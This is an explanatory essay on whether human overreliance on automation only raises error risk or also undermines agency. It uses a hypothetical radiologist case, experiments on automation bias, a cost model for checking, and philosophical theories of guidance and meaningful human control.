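# Whether overreliance on automation undermines agency or only raises the risk of error

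## What is complacency about automation, and what is in dispute?

Automation complacency is the habit of monitoring an automated system less than one should because one assumes it works. The term comes from aviation, where accident investigators found that crews had stopped checking systems that were already failing. Psychologists have since found the same habit in medicine and air-traffic control. Everyone accepts that it can lead to accidents, but there is disagreement about whether anything else is wrong with it. On one view, the only problem with not checking is that more errors get through. On another, a person who stops checking has already given up some control over what he does, even if the machine never errs. A third view holds that reliance gradually weakens the abilities people need to run their own affairs.

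An invented case shows how these views differ. Two radiologists, Ana and Ben, use the same software to draft reports on X-rays. Over one year they each sign the same 1,000 reports, and the software makes no errors. Ana compares a sample of the drafts with the images and is ready to overrule the software if she finds a fault. Ben signs every draft without checking, and would have signed a wrong one just as readily. At the end of the year, Ben's patients have fared exactly as well as Ana's. The dispute is over whether anything is wrong with how Ben worked and, if so, what.

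Most of Ben's case is already ordinary practice. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied 11,980 readings in live care for which radiologists had an AI draft to work from. Documentation became 15.5 percent more efficient, and the radiologists who assessed the reports found no change in accuracy. The invented part is the year without errors. A 2026 systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, describes a large study of chest X-ray reports that software wrote on its own. Missed findings turned up in 18.5 percent of readers' ratings of those reports, against 17.8 percent for reports by radiologists. The case still needs an error-free year, because if Ben's pile had contained a missed tumour, everyone would agree that something had gone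 wrong, but we couldn't tell whether the tumour was their only reason for thinking so.

### Complacency, bias and disposition

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, by Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), defines automation as the mechanization of tasks that people used to carry out. They reviewed the research and found that definitions of complacency vary but mostly share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, the monitoring is less frequent than some norm requires, and performance suffers as a result.

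If complacency has to end in a failure, as the last element requires, then Ben was not complacent. Merritt and colleagues object to researchers who infer complacency only from missed errors, calling the practice "somewhat circular" because it defines complacency partly by its assumed effect. Other researchers compare how often a person checks with how often he ideally would, which raises the separate problem of finding the ideal rate. There is also eye-tracking evidence that operators who missed automation failures had spent less time looking at the part of the screen that showed the automated process, which suggests that complacency is largely a matter of where attention goes. An eye-tracker could probably have distinguished Ana from Ben in the first week of January, even without an error.

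Automation bias, a related idea, means following an automated cue, or the absence of one, when accessible evidence contradicts it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) follow the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her co-workers in distinguishing two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction. Mosier's group put pilots in a simulated engine fire with an automated checklist that advised shutting down the wrong engine. Seventy-five percent complied, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine has not prompted him, as when a pilot on autopilot lets the aircraft drift from its planned altitude with the altimeter in plain view.

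Radiologists are susceptible to this too. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The suggestions were staged and the error rate was high, so these figures do not carry over to a working hospital. They do show that trained readers can be misled after a short run of correct answers, and Ben has seen a thousand in a row.

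Yet Ben made no error of either kind. Complacency and bias overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought the two into a single model, and Jovchevski and colleagues regard failing to look at contrary evidence as a weak form of bias, distinct from seeing it and following the machine anyway. But bias requires something for the person to get wrong, and every draft was correct, so the images gave Ben no sound reason to depart from any of them.

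Ben did have a complacent disposition all year. He tended not to check or intervene, even though nothing that year tested this tendency. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way if the occasion arises, and it can exist without the occasion, just as a wine glass is fragile while it sits in the cupboard.

Psychologists try to measure "complacency potential", a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new questionnaire items for it and gave them to 475 people online. Responses to the items about monitoring correlated at 0.42 with how often the same people said they would check a machine in a set of imagined situations. These self-reports may be a poor guide to what people do at work, but they let the researchers score people without first observing them miss an error.

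### Complacency as a vice

Outside human-factors research, "complacent" is a criticism of a person. The fullest analysis is by the philosopher Jason Kawall, whose *On Complacency* (2006) breaks the vice into four parts, each of which produces the next:

1. a culpable overestimate of one's accomplishments or status in some project;
2. an excessive satisfaction with oneself;
3. too weak a desire, or felt need, to keep up or reach an appropriate standard;
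4. a lack of appropriate effort that springs from the right motive.

One of Kawall's examples is a professor who has taught a course for years and no longer reads anything new for it because she believes the course is still good enough, though she ought to know better. An apathetic professor might do just as little, but she would not care how good the course was.

Kawall counts a mistaken belief as complacency only if it is culpable. He describes a donor who gives generously to a respected charity, where an employee steals the money. She is wrong about how much good she has done, but she is not complacent, because she had no reason to suspect the theft. W. K. Clifford's shipowner has doubts about an old vessel but talks himself out of them and sends it to sea full of emigrants, which Kawall counts as complacency mixed with self-deception. In a variation where the shipowner never has doubts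 and simply relies on the ship's record of safe voyages, he is complacent without deceiving himself. He is still culpable, because a shipowner ought to take more care and he could have found evidence that the ship was unsafe.

In Kawall's analysis, complacent people overestimate their own performance, whereas in most human-factors research they overestimate the machine's. Ben may judge the software correctly and still be complacent in Kawall's sense, if he thinks that signing a report amounts to reviewing it and should know that it does not. But if he knows he is not reviewing anything, and has good grounds for thinking that a review would add nothing, he makes no culpable overestimate. On this analysis he is then not complacent, however little he checks.

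The definition also doesn't mention a bad outcome. Kawall even allows that a complacent person may do everything the project requires, if he does it only to impress others or because he is forced to. So Ben could be complacent with no errors on his record, but the definition doesn't explain why his complacency would matter. Kawall says the "appropriate" level of effort depends largely on the practice, so we would have to ask what radiologists expect from a second reader, and whether they want one only for the patient's safety.

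### Agency and self-governance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. The debate about automation concerns a more specific capacity, acting for reasons. By this measure Ben is plainly an agent, because he signs on purpose and, if asked why, could say that the software is very good.

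Those who think Ben has lost something must therefore mean something more demanding, usually autonomy, or self-governance. This means directing one's actions by one's own judgements and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the conditions philosophers have proposed for autonomy into two kinds. Competency conditions require abilities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions require that a person's motives be in some sense his own, for instance because he would endorse them on reflection. Ben does not obviously fail either kind, since he trained as a radiologist, nobody is manipulating him, and he may be quite content with the way he works.

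According to the same entry, a person can be autonomous in general but lack autonomy in one matter, like an addicted smoker who runs his life well enough but cannot control his smoking. Ben's critics need only claim the same of him. They can grant that he chose his career, politics and holidays for himself and still deny that he governs what happens when he signs.

"Autonomy" has several meanings, though, and a critic who switches between them can make Ben's position look worse than it is. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four, and each raises a different question about the case.

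- As a capacity, autonomy is the ability to govern oneself. Ben may have it in full, since he could start checking tomorrow.
- As a condition, it is the state of actually governing oneself, or the quality that an action has when its author does so. Whether Ben's signatures have this quality is exactly what people disagree about.
- As an ideal, it is a standard of character to aim at. Ben may well fall short of it, but so do most people, and that is no special complaint about automation.
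- As a right, it is a person's sovereignty over his own life. Nobody has violated Ben's.

The dispute is first about autonomy as a condition of agents' actions. Jovchevski and colleagues say their arguments concern this condition, although they also draw on the capacities that such actions need. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), an agent who exercises the capacity for autonomy effectively is in the condition of autonomy. Someone can therefore have the capacity without using it. Damage to the capacity will also affect the condition sooner or later, so the debate includes the slower kind of harm.

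### Two questions and three accounts

Writers on overreliance often conflate two questions. The first is whether people who stop checking automated results harm the accuracy of those results or their own agency. The second is whether the disposition to overrely necessarily involves that harm or only makes it more probable. A night watchman who is asleep is necessarily failing to keep watch, whether or not a burglar comes, whereas smoking only makes lung disease more probable.

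The *risk-based account* combines accuracy with probability. On this account, overreliance is bad because, and only to the extent that, it makes errors more likely or more harmful. Ben exposed his patients to whatever chance there was of an error that he would have missed. A clean year does not show that the chance was nil, because he may have been lucky. If the software had an independent 3-in-1,000 chance of error on each report, the probability of no errors in a year of 1,000 reports would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about one in twenty. If the chance was nil, then on this account his overreliance was not bad.

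The *conceptual account* combines agency with necessity. It holds that a complacent disposition by its nature reduces self-governance in the matter concerned. On this view, Ben already had less control over his 1,000 reports than Ana had over hers on the first of January, before anything could go right or wrong.

The *erosion account* combines agency with probability. Overreliance harms the person, but only as a causal effect that develops over time. After years of signing, Ben may no longer be able to read an X-ray well enough to disagree with the software. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, lists a harm of this type among the ways AI could affect autonomy: people who routinely hand over decisions may lose the competence to make them.

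The remaining combination, accuracy with necessity, is the view that a person who does not check must produce errors. Ben's year is a counterexample, since he did not check and produced no errors.

The three accounts depend on different kinds of evidence. Counting missed findings can support or weaken the risk-based account, and testing radiologists before and after years of assisted work can do the same for the erosion account. The conceptual account depends on an argument about what control is, so data about errors and accidents, however grim, can neither refute nor support it.

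One author may use several of these kinds of argument. According to a review in Public Discourse, the technology writer Nicholas Carr worries about the safety risks of complacent pilots and doctors, but more centrally about technology's effect on human agency. Jovchevski and colleagues object to unexamined cues partly because these cues expose other people to avoidable harm. They apply their argument about autonomy only to operators who have seen the contrary evidence and still defer to the machine.

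### How a definition can decide the matter

How "overreliance" is defined can settle the dispute in advance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities, by accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately. The paper also counts cases of overreliance among 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of things that have gone wrong with AI. For that count, it uses a different definition, under which people relied on a system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation".

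Ben over-relied under one of these definitions but not under the other. If overreliance means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, nobody can over-rely on a perfect machine, because complete trust in it is correct, even for someone who has never thought about the matter. This definition settles the dispute in favor of the risk-based account without an argument. If overreliance means a disposition not to check, anybody can over-rely on anything, even a pocket calculator, and Ben did so a thousand times. This definition settles the dispute in favor of his critics, also without an argument, because the "over" in "overreliance" already implies that not checking is a fault.

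The wording of the incident count falls somewhere between the two because "adequate" checking can be read in two ways. If it means as much checking as the error rate requires, a perfect machine requires none, and the second definition reduces to the first. If it means as much as a person needs to stay in charge of what he signs, the wording assumes the conceptual account. The count could not have tested the difference anyway, because a database of incidents has no entry for a year in which nothing happened.

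It is safer to keep two terms separate. *Overreliance* means relying on a system more than its reliability in the case at hand warrants, and *complacent disposition* means a standing tendency not to check. Ana is careful, but she over-relies if she approves a draft on a rare condition that the software handles badly. Ben does not over-rely if his software really is perfect, but his complacent disposition is just as strong. Whether the disposition is a fault in that case, and what kind of fault, has to be argued.

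## How does the risk-based account explain what is wrong, and how large is the risk?

The risk-based account comes mainly from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. Researchers in this field would ask whether Ben should have taken the time to check, given how often the software is wrong and how serious a missed error is.

*Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes a 2012 paper in which Gemma Innes-Jones proposes dropping the word "complacency" and talking only about risk. In her view, a person who skips a precaution either fails to perceive a risk or perceives it and tolerates it. British rail investigators considered her approach when they examined near misses among track workers. In one, near Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back after lunch beside a line that was open to trains, because they had done so earlier without incident.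 On Innes-Jones's account, the walk was wrong only because a train might have hit them.

### Why people stop checking

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Engineers automate the routine work and leave the operator to deal with abnormal conditions, so his job becomes waiting for something to go wrong. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Even an attentive operator may not help much, because if a company installed the computer to make better decisions than people do, he has no good way to tell which of its decisions to reject. He also gets out of practice at doing the job by hand.

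Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains complacency by attention and trust. Complacency appears when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. They neglect the automated task because they trust it to run by itself, but they keep watching a machine that is visibly unreliable. Experts are as prone to complacency as novices, and long practice does not cure it. Adding a second operator helps less than one might expect, because people tend to put in less effort when they share a task, including the task of monitoring a machine.

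Jovchevski and colleagues find two explanations of automation bias in the research. The first is that people follow the machine to save themselves the effort of looking for other information. The second is that they trust it more than its reliability warrants. In one study, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her co-workers found only a weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and following a computer's wrong instructions. But in their earlier work, where participants could see the contrary information with little effort, the same belief strongly predicted compliance. Trust may therefore matter most when checking is easy, while the wish to save effort may matter most when checking is hard.

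### When a check is worth making

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki gave a further reason not to infer complacency from missed faults. Someone watching several displays must sometimes look away from each one, so even an ideal monitor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. They argued that an operator is complacent only if he looks at the automated display less often than an optimal monitor would. If he looks that often and still misses the fault, then, in words that Aerossurance quotes, "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

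*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a standard of this kind to earlier data from a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model scored each way of dividing attention between the tasks by its efficiency. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than others, and researchers had attributed their poor performance to complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when it should have become less efficient if reliable automation had made them complacent.

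For a single decision about whether to check, the optimal standard reduces to a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, *L* the loss if a wrong answer gets through, and *c* the cost of the check, including whatever else the person could have done with the time. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, it is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, for the errors that slip past anyway, plus *c*. Checking therefore pays when

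*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents. Someone may follow the machine to avoid the effort *c*, or because they trust it too much and so underestimate *p*.

Suppose that a careful look at an X-ray catches 60 percent of the software's errors, that a missed error does 1,000 units of harm, and that a check takes effort equivalent to 5 units of harm. If the software gets 2 percent of drafts wrong, a check prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 12 units of expected harm. This outweighs the effort, so Ben is at fault for not checking. Over 1,000 reports, he saves 5,000 units of effort and exposes his patients to 12,000 units of avoidable harm. If the software gets only 0.2 percent of drafts wrong, a check prevents 1.2 units, and Ben is right not to make one. Ana then wastes resources, because each of her checks takes 5 units of effort to prevent 1.2 units of harm.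 The break-even error rate is 5 ÷ 600, or about one draft in 120.

Ben signs whatever the software drafts, and he would do so at either error rate. If the supplier installed an update that cut the rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, he would stop being at fault without changing his behavior. This is not odd on the risk-based account, because what matters is the danger to patients, and the update would remove most of it.

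On the risk-based account, Ben's disposition is still open to criticism, but only for what it might lead to. Error rates change, and Ben would not respond if they did. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the software's error rate has risen from 0.2 percent to 2 percent. If it has, a radiologist who would notice and start checking saves 12 − 5 = 7 units per report. The ability to notice, which Ben lacks, therefore has an expected value of 0.7 units per report, before subtracting the effort of staying alert. The same calculation would give zero if the error rate could never rise above the break-even point.

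### The control problem

*p* and *d* are connected, although the rule treats them as separate quantities. As a machine makes fewer errors, people trust it more and catch fewer of the errors that remain. The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors call this the "control problem", the tendency of people who supervise a reliable but imperfect system to become complacent, over-rely on it, or doubt themselves too readily.

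Zerilli and his co-authors divide the problem into four parts. The machine may work too fast or in too complicated a way for anyone to follow, as in high-frequency trading, where a fault can affect many more trades before a person has diagnosed it. Operators' attention fades during long periods of watching, their trust grows until they assume that the system cannot fail, and their skills decline with disuse. Zerilli and his co-authors concentrate on trust, and argue that it does the most damage at an intermediate level of reliability, where the machine is good enough to make operators complacent but still makes mistakes that matter. Operators stay alert with a plainly bad machine, and although a nearly perfect one makes them complacent, it leaves them little to miss.

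A better machine can produce worse results. In a hypothetical example, radiologists working without software get 1.5 percent of reports wrong, and a hospital can choose between three products.

| Software | Drafts with an error | Share of errors the radiologist catches | Reports still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| B | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |
| C | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% |

Product B is more accurate than product A, but more errors reach patients, because radiologists have stopped looking for them. The hospital would have done better with no software. Product C is safe even though nobody checks it.

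This is why Zerilli and his co-authors would generally keep such tools out of high-stakes and safety-critical decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the decision or the part of it they take over. A hospital that buys product B because "a doctor always reviews the draft" is relying on a review that the product discourages, so the software has to be good enough without it. Zerilli and his co-authors allow some exceptions, such as an obviously fallible tool that a judge treats as one piece of evidence among others, but warn that the control problem can return unnoticed as the tool improves.

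Experiments can measure how steeply vigilance falls. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, participants worked with decision aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time. They benefited much less from good advice than an ideal user would have, but they still told the cases apart better with the two more reliable aids than with the least reliable one. However, they had to make their own judgement on every trial, which may have kept them more alert than someone who only watches a machine.

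### Applying the rule

Ben could apply the rule only if he knew the error rate, and people in his position rarely do. A risk assessment system introduced in Washington, D.C., in 2004 was in use for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. The AI Now Institute, a research group, attributed the delay to a long-held assumption that someone had rigorously validated the system.

People who don't check also can't find out the error rate. Ben's year was free of errors, but he knows only that nobody has complained. Ana's sample gives her some evidence, but she needs a large one. At the break-even error rate, with checks that catch 60 percent of errors, she would find a fault about once in every 200 drafts she checked. The probability of finding no faults in 600 checks would then be 0.995 to the power of 600, or about 5 percent. So she would have to check roughly 600 drafts and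 find nothing before she could be reasonably confident that checking was not worth the trouble. This would cost 3,000 units, but it may be worth it if she expects to use the software for years, even if every draft turns out to be correct.

The calculation also assumes that every draft is equally likely to be wrong, but in practice errors cluster. Suppose the software makes two errors in 1,000 drafts, both among 50 drafts on a rare condition. The average error rate is 0.2 percent, at which checking isn't worthwhile. Among those 50 drafts, however, the rate is 4 percent, and each check is worth 24 units. The right policy is to check those 50 and sign the rest unchecked, which neither Ben's habit nor a duty to check everything would achieve.

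Errors can cluster in time as well. If a faulty update spoils 20 of the 1,000 drafts in one year out of ten and the software is otherwise perfect, the average error rate is again 0.2 percent. Nine years in ten are free of errors, compared with only about one in seven if errors were independent. A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it appears if the risk is a bad update that has not happened yet.

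The rule is hardest to apply when a single error can be disastrous. Jovchevski and colleagues recount that American Patriot missile batteries fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. Suppose that an error by Ben's software could cause a loss of 100,000 units instead of 1,000. The break-even error rate falls to one draft in 12,000. To be confident that the true rate was lower than this, he would have to check about 60,000 drafts without finding an error, which would take sixty years at his present pace. The error rate that the rule requires becomes impossible to measure long before losses reach the scale of a shot-down aircraft, so people have to judge how much to trust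 the machine's design.

How much a check delays other work also varies. When 200 X-rays are waiting on a given night, a second look at one of them delays another patient's diagnosis. Jovchevski and colleagues say that errors caused by an unreasonable workload do not always count as automation bias, even when the operator had contrary evidence in front of him. This fits Moray and Inagaki's view that the people who designed the work may be at fault.

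These difficulties don't refute the risk-based account, but they make its verdicts uncertain and often stricter than the simple calculation suggests. If Ben cannot know the error rate, and errors may occur all at once or have serious consequences, then on this account he should usually check at least a sample. In most real hospitals, his habit would therefore be as wrong on this account as on its rivals, though for a different reason.

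### Experiments with wrong advice

Most experiments on overreliance measure how often people accept a machine's wrong answer. In Mosier's cockpit study, three-quarters of the pilots did so when an automated checklist named the wrong engine. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 medical students a simulated prescribing system with safety alerts. They warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to double-check against a drug reference. According to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 percent compared with no alerts, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6 percent. On those figures, the system would reduce errors overall as long as fewer than about 40 percent of its alerts were wrong.

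Patients have been harmed this way. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, wanted to isolate the cases in which AI advice leads an expert to abandon a correct answer. They asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later the participants estimated the same images again with the output of a real AI model in view. The model was accurate on about half of the images and made many genuine mistakes on the others,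 because the researchers had trained it on only one of the three collections the images came from.

Some molecular tests need a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that line. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7 percent, a participant who had been right the first time switched to a wrong answer that matched the model's. In another 29, the model led a participant from a wrong answer to a right one. The aided estimates were still closer to the truth on average, and without time pressure the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But at the 25 percent line, the one point where the estimates would affect a decision about a patient, the model did slightly more harm than good.

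The 7 percent is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the model was right, so the chance that a wrong suggestion overturned a correct answer must be higher. But nobody estimated the images twice without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation among people whose first estimates were close to the line between correct and incorrect.

Rosbach and colleagues also limited participants to ten seconds per image for half of the images. There were 19 reversals with the time limit and 19 without, but the wrong answers were further from the truth under the limit, by an average of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. The researchers did not test this difference statistically because there were so few cases. They also measured how far people moved towards the model, on a scale from 0 for no movement to 1 for complete adoption. Across all the images, the average was 0.49 without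 the time limit and 0.55 with it, so a person can evidently follow a machine in part. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studies automation bias in the same field together with anchoring, the influence of an initial figure on a later estimate.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran much larger experiments with members of the public, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total. Participants answered seven puzzles from a test in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could use or ignore a chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a confident explanation.

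In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those who worked alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was faulty. People who had the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the trials. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 77.0 out of 100, against 65.3 for those who worked alone.

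The 79.8 percent figure covers only the faulty trials on which people chose to consult the chatbot. As a share of all faulty trials, it comes to about 42 percent. It also includes people who would have made the same mistake by themselves, since the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that most people find tempting. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the damage the chatbot did, and it is still a large fall given that using the chatbot was optional.

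In Shaw and Nave's pooled experiments, participants who consulted a faulty chatbot followed its answer in 73.2 percent of cases, rejected it and got the puzzle right in 19.7 percent, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1 percent. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to.

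Their third experiment comes closest to testing the checking rule. The researchers recruited 450 people online. They gave about half of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither. In the rule's terms, the money raised *L* and the feedback gave people a way to learn *p*. Every participant also answered one puzzle without the chatbot, for comparison.

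| Puzzles answered correctly | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accurate chatbot available | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Faulty chatbot available | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People responded in the direction the rule recommends. Among those who consulted a faulty chatbot, the share who rejected its answer rose from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. They also followed correct answers more often, in 92.2 percent of cases instead of 87.6, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. But the rewarded group still did almost 19 points worse with a faulty chatbot than they could alone. Since the reward and the feedback were given together, the experiment cannot show which made the difference.

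For the group without rewards, a wrong answer had no consequence except perhaps some hurt pride. With *L* close to zero, no check is worth making under the rule, however often the chatbot errs. Some of these people may have been sensibly saving effort, and Shaw and Nave say that handing a judgement over to a machine is not inherently irrational. A radiologist has much stronger reasons to check than they did, but he also meets errors far less often, which on Zerilli's argument would make him less likely to spot one. The experiments therefore show that people readily accept wrong answers, but their percentages can't be applied to Ben's hospital. To find the risk there, someone would have to measure the software's error rate and the radiologists' vigilance together, at the low error rates that make vigilance hard to sustain.

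### Rejecting good advice

People also rely on automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of a machine that would have helped "disuse". More recent research calls a tendency similar to disuse "algorithm aversion". Berkeley Dietvorst and his co-authors reported in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake often avoided it afterwards, even when it did better than human judgement. In other experiments, people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, so neither tendency holds everywhere. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study mostly kept their first judgement when the model contradicted it, whether the model was right or wrong.

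For the risk-based account, too little reliance is wrong for the same reason as too much, because both let avoidable errors through. The simple rule leaves this out, since it assumes that a check never spoils a correct answer. If a person who checks wrongly overrules a correct answer with probability *f*, and this does as much harm as missing an error, checking pays only when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*.

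In the earlier case, Ben's software gets 2 percent of drafts wrong and checking prevents 12 units of harm. If he wrongly overruled just 1 percent of the correct drafts, his checks would do 9.8 units of harm and take effort worth another 5, so he would do better to keep signing without checking. People can easily overrule good advice that often. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who consulted an accurate chatbot rejected its answer 7.3 percent of the time. On this account, a radiologist's readiness to overrule the software is valuable only if he can tell when to do it.

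### What the experiments measure

All of these experiments detect overreliance by planting or waiting for a wrong answer and recording whether someone accepts it. Shaw and Nave call this acceptance "cognitive surrender" and describe it as giving up control over one's own thinking. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it. But they count both only on trials where the chatbot was wrong. They score a trial as surrender if the participant followed the chatbot's answer, and as offloading if the participant rejected that answer and got the puzzle right.

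This method is reasonable for the risk-based account, because the harm on that account is wrong answers getting through. As a measure of self-governance, it can err in both directions. A participant who works hard at a puzzle, weighs the chatbot's explanation and is convinced by a wrong answer counts as having surrendered, while one who copies a correct answer without reading the question does not. In the first of the chatbot experiments, participants who consulted an accurate chatbot gave its answer more than nine times in ten, and their answers don't show which of them had thought about it. If Ana and Ben took the same test with a machine that was always right, they could get identical scores.

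## Can a person lack control even though nothing goes wrong?

If the software makes no mistakes for a year, Ana and Ben differ only in what they would have done if it had made one. The conceptual account is right only if this difference matters even when the software never makes a mistake. One argument that it does matter starts from a theory of what control is.

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked what distinguishes the things people do from the movements that merely happen to them. Raising an arm is an action, but the widening of a person's pupils when the light fades is not. Many philosophers followed Donald Davidson, who held that a movement is an action if the person's own prior desires and beliefs caused it in the right way. Frankfurt argued instead that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is happening.

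Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt held that he still guides the car, because "he was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so fairly effectively. If he had fallen asleep at the top of the hill, the car might have taken the same path, but nobody would have been guiding it. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls guidance a passive form of control, since a person can have it without doing anything.

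The argument against complacency applies this idea to people who work with machines:

1. A person guides an outcome only if he is prepared to intervene when it starts to go wrong, and is able to.
2. A person with a complacent disposition is not prepared to intervene.
3. Therefore, a person with a complacent disposition does not guide the outcome, however well it turns out.

Ana is like the driver who stays awake, because she leaves the drafts as they are but would overrule one if she found a fault. Ben's reports were right, but he would have sent them out even if they had been wrong, so he is like the driver who falls asleep.

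Signing is still Ben's action, since he guides his hand and would correct himself if he clicked the wrong button. He even guides the flow of paperwork, since he would presumably call the IT department if the program froze. But he does not guide whether the reports are accurate.

### Control as responsiveness to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a fuller theory in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They use "guidance control" to mean the kind of control that makes a person morally responsible for an action. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out its two conditions before adapting them to machines.

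The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, which means that in a wide enough range of situations it lets the person recognize a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may know that he should help a person in trouble on the street but be unable to make himself go outside. The process must also be the person's own. The person must believe, on proper evidence, that his decisions affect the world and that others may blame or praise him for them. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin meets this condition, because he chose the method knowing that it was random.

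Ben probably meets it too. He knows that his signature releases a report and that he may have to answer for it. But if the draft had missed a tumour, he would have had a strong reason not to sign, and he would have signed anyway. The software makes his method far more accurate than tossing a coin, but his own contribution depends on the image no more than a coin toss would.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to clarify the phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. Putting a person somewhere in the process is not enough, because his job may consist in "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", as an earlier paper on weapons put it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two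 necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system, including its human operators, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold him responsible for its effects.

They base tracking partly on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it if it were false. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results, but it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Ben's signatures have the same weakness. Every report he signed was correct, but he signed it only because there was a draft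 to sign.

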